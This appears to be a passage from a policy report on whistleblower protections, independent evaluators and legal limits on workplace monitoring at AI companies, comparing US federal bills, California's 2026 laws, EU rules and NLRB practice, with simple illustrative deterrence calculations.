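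Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to strengthen it. The bill covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report to Congress, regulators, the attorney general or a manager with power to act. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, receive double back pay and claim damages. An arbitration clause could not keep the case private in the way that Meta's may keep its employees' claims private.

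The researcher in the example would have trouble qualifying, though. The bill protects reports of violations of federal law, so reporting that the company had broken California's transparency rules would not count. It also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only where the company failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues point out that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. A company that had held one meeting about the hidden test might argue that it had responded.

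Double back pay might also only roughly replace what an engineer lost, because courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If unvested shares don't count, doubling the rest would give an engineer 86% to 112% of their normal total pay. The bill also doesn't mention immigration status, and an employee on a work visa could have to leave the country long before winning a case.

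The bill would stop an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure. By then the agreement may already have deterred other employees from speaking, because someone who reads "you may not discuss this with anyone" can't be sure that a court would disregard it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the office of the lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, blames such agreements for a chilling effect on AI staff. Gitau and colleagues suggest copying a securities rule that makes it illegal to impede a report, even if nobody can show that the agreement silenced a particular person. This would protect employees while they are still deciding whether to speak.

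### Protection before and after the company knows

This example applies the deterrence account to the researcher's decision, again with invented numbers. Reporting is worth 5 units to the researcher, and punishment would be a loss of 100. Using its logs, the company identifies 90% of people who report something, and it punishes 30% of them. A law against retaliation cuts the 30% to 15% and lets people who are punished recover an average of 30 of the 100 units. A confidential channel reduces the chance of identification to 10%.

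| Expected loss from reporting | No law against retaliation | Law against retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored company systems | 27 | 9.5 |
| Confidential channel | 3 | 1.1 |

The law removes about two-thirds of the expected loss, but the researcher still stays silent because the remaining loss, 9.5, is more than 5. The confidential channel is enough even without the law. The law could also be enough by itself if it were so effective that companies punished only one in 20 of the people they identified, because the expected loss on monitored systems would then be about 3. But on the conformity account, even a very effective law would leave some people silent.

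Even a confidential report can reveal its author if few people saw the hidden test it describes. Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit, because a fired researcher has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, and the company can reply that it didn't know who made the disclosure. Monitoring records might then help the researcher, for instance by showing that someone in security had searched the researcher's file history the week before the dismissal.

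*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and financial rewards. Its cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. A reward could raise the value of reporting from 5 to 50, which would outweigh even the 27 in the table. SB 53 offers no reward. However, all 30 people in the dataset blew the whistle, so their cases show more about what helped people who came forward than about what would have persuaded those who never did.

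### Company policies and surveys of insiders

Internal channels matter because most whistleblowers seem to try them first. *Call on AI Companies*, a post asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US securities regulator's reward programme. About three-quarters of insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally.

OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls it quite general, with little detail about how the company protects people who use it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. This gives employees a reason to hesitate before accusing the company, even though a lawyer can investigate a complaint honestly. Anthropic had not yet released its own policy when the article was written.

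Publishing a policy lets outsiders check for such conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show whether the reporting channel works. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, rates companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. AIWI notes that these ratings evaluate only transparency. A company with a clearly written policy could therefore score well even if its staff were all too afraid to use it.

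AIWI, with Coventry University, is surveying staff to find out whether they would use these channels. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops people from speaking up. Participants can also book an interview. AIWI has not given a sample size. It has promised a report, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

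The survey's design shows how hard it is to study people who fear identification. AIWI tells participants to use a personal device and network, and doesn't require them to name their employer. To screen out impostors, it relies on its recruitment methods, trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and a search for contradictory answers. It promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless, since such metadata needn't identify anyone, but a nervous employee who noticed the contradiction could easily abandon the survey. As in the unions' survey of their members, the people who answer may also be unrepresentative.

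AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people who have a concern but don't want to accuse anybody. An insider can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. Before deciding whether there was anything to report, the researcher could ask, for example, whether it is normal to leave out a certain kind of test. But again, they would need a device that the company doesn't monitor.

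### The objection about trade secrets

AI companies worry that whistleblower laws will encourage staff to reveal secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An employee may also be mistaken about the danger, and the company cannot take back a secret once a rival has read it.

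At least one AI company has supported legal protection for whistleblowers. Before SB 53 passed, a California Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among its supporters. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others wanted changes.

The objection that whistleblowing could expose company secrets is strong against a general right to tell the press, but much weaker against confidential reports to officials. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets and security before passing one on. Federal law protects people from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* argues that a system designed to account for secrets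 and confidentiality agreements would not stifle innovation. Officials can leak reports or be hacked, but a report to a state lawyer is still a much smaller threat to a company than a newspaper article.

The case where officials do nothing is harder, because under SB 53 the researcher would then have no protected way to warn the public. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure if other channels had failed or were clearly futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but never for classified information. Companies could reasonably reply that a worried employee is a poor judge of futility. A compromise would protect disclosure of the danger but not of technical details that the public doesn't need. That would cover the hidden test, but The Information's article on Astra would again be a hard case.

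### Outside assessors

Bad news can also reach the public through people who don't work for the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team internal access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with about as much access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into them.

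The new terms, as written, are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication review.

Since then, METR has given Anthropic at least some unwelcome news. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee who had used confidential evidence to contradict Anthropic publicly in this way would have risked their job.

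Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing. Anthropic gave up its veto but did not publish more of the evidence. The most likely reason is that METR saw much more material this time that Anthropic had reason to withhold. The earlier review had relied only on an internal version of the risk report.

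OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work at OpenAI within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

### Talking to an assessor unobserved

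Assessors with good access could help the researcher without anyone making a report. If METR's team can open the same files as the company's risk staff, it may find the hidden test by itself. Even a hint over lunch to look at the March results could be enough, and the company might never learn about the hint. This is an advantage over a hotline, whose staff would have to ask the company for the file.

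But a researcher's written hint to METR would probably pass through company systems, because the METR team uses Anthropic's equipment. Employers can usually read what people send on their systems, though it is unclear whether Anthropic can read messages between its staff and METR. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for the most sensitive projects. These measures mainly prevent leaks about matters such as unreleased models and METR's dealings with particular companies, whereas the researcher needs METR to keep their name secret from Anthropic.

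METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so that part of the law doesn't protect an employee who tells only METR about the hidden test. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would not cover an evaluator who reported wrongdoing at an AI company, because the evaluator works for another organisation.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Those examiners are usually government officials, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Federal law also protects bank employees who tell regulators about possible violations. METR has no comparable powers, and staff who speak to it have no comparable protection. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and their independence. The proposal could include such powers for evaluators and protection for staff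 who speak to them.

Staff at OpenAI have particular reason to be careful after the disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who said the company objected to how he communicated with METR. A written rule on what staff may discuss with assessors would help. OpenAI could also give its assessors phones and email accounts that it doesn't control, and promise not to record who meets them, so that people can talk unobserved. The assessors could then remove the person's name before telling the company about a problem, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

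## Legal limits on workplace monitoring

Whistleblower laws protect people who report particular kinds of danger. Limits on monitoring can help many more employees, including those who only want to criticise a manager's plan or try something that may not work. American employers have traditionally been free to read almost anything staff write on company systems. California tightened its rules in 2026, and European countries have restricted workplace monitoring for much longer.

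### California's 2026 laws

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

| Law | Main effect | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people | 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems | 1 January 2027 |
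| AB 1331 | Bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms and generally lets employees leave tracking devices outside | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 951 | Adds information about AI to the advance notice of a mass layoff, if AI substantially caused the job losses | Probably 1 January 2027 |

Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* gives the date for AB 1883. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that the same date is the default for California laws that don't set their own.

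SB 947 matters most for dissent. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. If an employer relies primarily on such an output to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer must first corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the software used.

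The word "primarily" gives employers wide discretion. A company could use software to draw up a list of suspected leakers, interview them all, and say the interviews decided the matter. The reviewer may also corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Rechecking that data would reveal a misinterpreted message, but it would not explain a low productivity score for someone who had been on leave, because the activity logs would correctly show no activity.

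SB 947 could help employees who, like those suing Meta, can't see how their employer chose them for layoffs. They or an official must first show that the employer used an automated system for the decision. The employer must then prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. SB 951 wouldn't help show that an employer used such a system, because it applies when AI replaces jobs, not when AI selects which employees to lay off.

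### Predictions that remain legal

Under SB 947, employers may not use software to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". This clumsy wording seems to forbid prediction only when it is combined with punishment. A company could apparently still score its staff on how likely they are to join a union, as long as it didn't punish them because of the score.

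Legislators had considered banning such predictions outright. As it stood in May 2026, AB 1883 would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity. California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) lists examples from the bill's author, Isaac Bryan. Whole Foods had used heat maps of stores at high risk of unionising, and Google had a system that alerted managers to internal meetings of 100 or more employees. A tool called Perceptyx could reportedly create a "union vulnerability index" from staff surveys and other information.

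GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the final law covers only emotions and neural data. SB 947 was also narrowed. The version the state Senate approved would have banned using workers' personal information to predict their behavior, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill also lost workers' rights to sue for damages and to get a copy of the last 12 months of their data.

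Of the provisions that were cut, the ban on predictions is probably the most important for chilling effects, because employees have little reason to trust managers to ignore a loyalty score once they have one.

### European limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires employers to have a specific, legitimate purpose for collecting personal data, to collect no more than they need for it, and to delete the data when they no longer need it. Employers usually can't rely on employees' consent, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Data about political opinions and union membership gets extra protection. People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means.

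The European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, set out its own test in Bărbulescu v. Romania. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer. His employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to communicate with customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, then produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It fired him for breaking its rule against private use of company resources.

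In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled 11–6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee's private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts must consider whether the employee knew in advance about the monitoring and its extent, how intrusive it was, and whether the employer had a good reason for it. They must also consider whether less intrusive monitoring would have worked, what the employer did with the results, and what safeguards existed.

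Courts weigh these factors together, so an employer can sometimes lawfully monitor workers without telling them. In López Ribalda v. Spain (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the managers reasonably suspected serious theft and filmed for only ten days. Permanently searching everyone's messages would be much harder to justify on that reasoning.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so it does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the words in a message. California's AB 1883 has no such limit, so from January it will apparently forbid employers to scan chat messages for signs of anger.

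The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to the protection that California dropped. It covers only people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, so it does not protect an office worker at a software company. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations, infer their political opinions, or predict whether they will exercise fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact one another privately, and may not monitor those communications.

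In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within a company. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it for monitoring. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The requirement depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company could not access the data.

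### Collective complaint in the United States

In states without their own rules, the main protection for American employees who object to monitoring is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. The Act usually protects two engineers who jointly complain about their employer recording their screens, but a single engineer who privately tells a manager that a product is unsafe usually has no protection under it. Supervisors and independent contractors aren't covered.

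The law has long forbidden employers to spy on union activity or to give the impression that they are doing so. The second rule is unusual because it directly addresses the chilling effect. A manager can violate it by falsely hinting that the company is reading organisers' messages.

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, proposed applying this idea to modern software. Her memo urged the board to penalise "omnipresent surveillance" that tended to impair employees' rights, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) explains that the board would have presumed such monitoring illegal unless the employer could rebut the presumption. Employees would not have needed to prove that anyone had punished them.

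The memo was only a proposal to the board. The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* records that it was withdrawn on 14 February 2025, after a change of administration. Spying on organisers is still illegal, but the board's prosecutors no longer push for the broader test.

The board has since become friendlier to employers. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which let the board start reconsidering union-friendly precedents, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. On 23 September the board made it easier for employers to discipline people for abusive conduct during protected activity. Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) reports that finding a violation now requires evidence that the employer was hostile to the activity itself. The change matters more when an employer can search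 every message, because a long, angry discussion about working conditions will often contain at least one insult.

In October the NLRB upheld a Tesla rule restricting the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organising, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. Rules like this push organisers onto their own phones, which makes it harder for them to reach colleagues but also harder for the employer to read what they write.

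### Which part of the chill each rule removes

| Kind of rule | Example | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | California's privacy rules | Uncertainty about who is watching and why | The monitoring and any punishment |
| Limits on purpose | GDPR | The chance that a discovery leads to punishment | Doubt about whether the employer obeys |
| Bans on inferences | AB 1883, Platform Work Directive | Fear of a score based on moods or predicted behaviour | Fear about what people openly say |
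| Limits on retention and access | GDPR | Fear of future managers and of prying colleagues | Fear of current managers |
| Human review | SB 947 | Punishment caused by software errors | Deliberate punishment of critics |
| A say for workers | German works councils | The employer's power to change the rules alone | Pressure to agree with colleagues |

Human review can protect employees whom the software has wrongly flagged, but not an employee correctly flagged for calling the chief executive's plan reckless. Even when the software is wrong, review helps only if reviewers follow the procedures, and Sania and colleagues found that they often don't.

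Limits on purpose and retention do more for critics. Suppose that speaking up is again worth 5 units and punishment would be a loss of 100, and that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody finds an old message and punishes its author. If the employer keeps the message for ten years, the chance of punishment is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

and the expected loss is 18, so the employee says nothing. If the employer deletes it after a year, the expected loss is only 2, and speaking up is worthwhile.

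On the conformity account, people would still feel watched during that year. Only rules that stop the recording itself would help, and California's new laws stop it in very few places. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) contains the ban on surveillance in bathrooms. An earlier version also covered break rooms, where employees are much more likely to discuss their managers or an unfinished idea. The curtains in the Chinese phone factory suggest that this kind of private space can benefit employers too.

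### Notice can also silence people

A notice can increase the chilling effect by telling people about monitoring they may not have known about. The best evidence is the drop in sensitive Google searches after the Snowden disclosures, though a leak about secret spying is more alarming than a page in a staff handbook.

The evidence in favour of notice, from Ravid's analysis and from operating rooms with cameras, mostly concerns how satisfied people were and how readily they accepted monitoring. It doesn't show that they spoke more freely.

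Whether a notice makes people speak more or less depends on what they believed before. Suppose 1,000 employees would each like to criticise a plan, with the same gains and losses as before. Half think there is a 2% chance of detection and punishment, so they speak, and half think it is 20%, so they stay silent. If a truthful notice states that the chance is 20%, the 500 who were speaking also fall silent. If it states that the chance is 2%, and employees believe it, the 500 who were silent also speak.

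A useful notice therefore has to describe the limits on monitoring, but the one New York State requires is too broad to tell employees what monitoring is likely. Since 2022, private employers there have had to warn new staff that all their calls, emails and internet use on the employer's systems may be monitored at any time and by any lawful means.

California has avoided a general duty of this kind. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, the predecessor of SB 947, over its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied to "even the most innocuous tools", according to Brightmine's *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*. He was concerned about the burden on businesses, but a list of every harmless tool could also make employees feel more watched than they are. The notice in SB 947 has a different problem because it comes with the disciplinary decision, which is too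 late to help employees who are still deciding what to write.

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require larger businesses to tell people beforehand how an automated system uses their data to make important employment decisions, according to Argento, Gordon and Ray in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*. But employers can avoid these rules if a qualified person analyses the output and has the authority to change the decision.

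In Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, students checked by a machine told the biggest lies mostly when the rules were secret. This suggests that precise notices don't help people cheat, as some employers may worry they will, although a laboratory lottery may not reflect how people behave at work. A security team still has good reason to keep its methods for catching spies secret, but it can also publish a rule against searching for critics.

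### Employers' reasons and costs

Some monitoring protects employees from each other. An employer that ignores harassment can be liable for it, and messages are often the best evidence of what happened. Companies also need records to investigate break-ins and theft, and AI companies need them to find out what their AI agents have done.

Other laws require firms to keep records. American stockbrokers must generally keep business messages for at least three years, and regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021, largely because staff did business on private apps. These firms could not legally delete all messages after 30 days. They could still restrict who may search the messages and for what, which would protect critics without destroying evidence.

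Business groups also objected that a complete ban on emotion inference would stop useful tools, such as those that detect unsafe driving. Legislators added a broad exception to AB 1883 for tools that ensure safety. The exception would probably allow headbands like those that reduced accidents at the Australian mining company, even though they collect neural data. But a careless reading of "safety" could also excuse software that looks for angry employees in case they become violent.

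Argento and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, describe a required risk assessment that covers seven factors, needs an executive's written attestation and must be updated at least every three years. Employers can't use an automated decision system if its privacy risks outweigh its benefits. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* adds that software that infers performance or reliability from systematic observation of employees requires an assessment. The deadline is 31 December 2027 for monitoring that began before 2026 and is still running, according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*.

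Most of these privacy rules apply only to businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million or large amounts of personal data. SB 947 has no minimum business size, so a small shop that uses scheduling software to decide whom to discipline would have to follow it. The shop could avoid most of the cost of complying by having a person make the decision instead.

### Enforcement so far

None of California's four new laws has taken effect, so their effectiveness is still unknown, but the small penalties are not encouraging. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and AB 1883 sets a maximum of $500. If a court counted one violation per employee, a company that illegally tracked the emotions of 1,000 call-centre workers would owe at most $500,000 in civil penalties, although officials can also seek injunctions and punitive damages.

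The legislature's analysis of AB 1883 estimated that enforcement could cost the Labor Commissioner millions of dollars and noted that the office mainly deals with wages and hours. The state's Department of Justice expected no significant extra work, which implies it didn't plan to bring many cases.

The NLRB struggles to handle its existing cases. In *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, its acting general counsel withdrew the surveillance memo and others, blaming an unsustainable backlog and warning that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing". Boyle (2026), in *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, argues that the agency has since made complaints harder to submit instead of asking for more staff. The Act also doesn't let the board fine employers for retaliation. The board can mainly order them to reinstate workers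 and compensate them for their losses, which does little to deter a large company.

Bărbulescu waited ten years for a judgment and received only his legal costs. European regulators can impose much larger fines, up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue under the GDPR. In December 2023, France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, partly for tracking workers' pauses too closely and keeping the data too long. Amazon disputed the findings.

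In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Some of the information came from casual conversations, and managers used the notes in decisions about people's jobs. The practice had gone on since at least 2014 and came to light only because a configuration error in October 2019 made the notes visible across the company for several hours.
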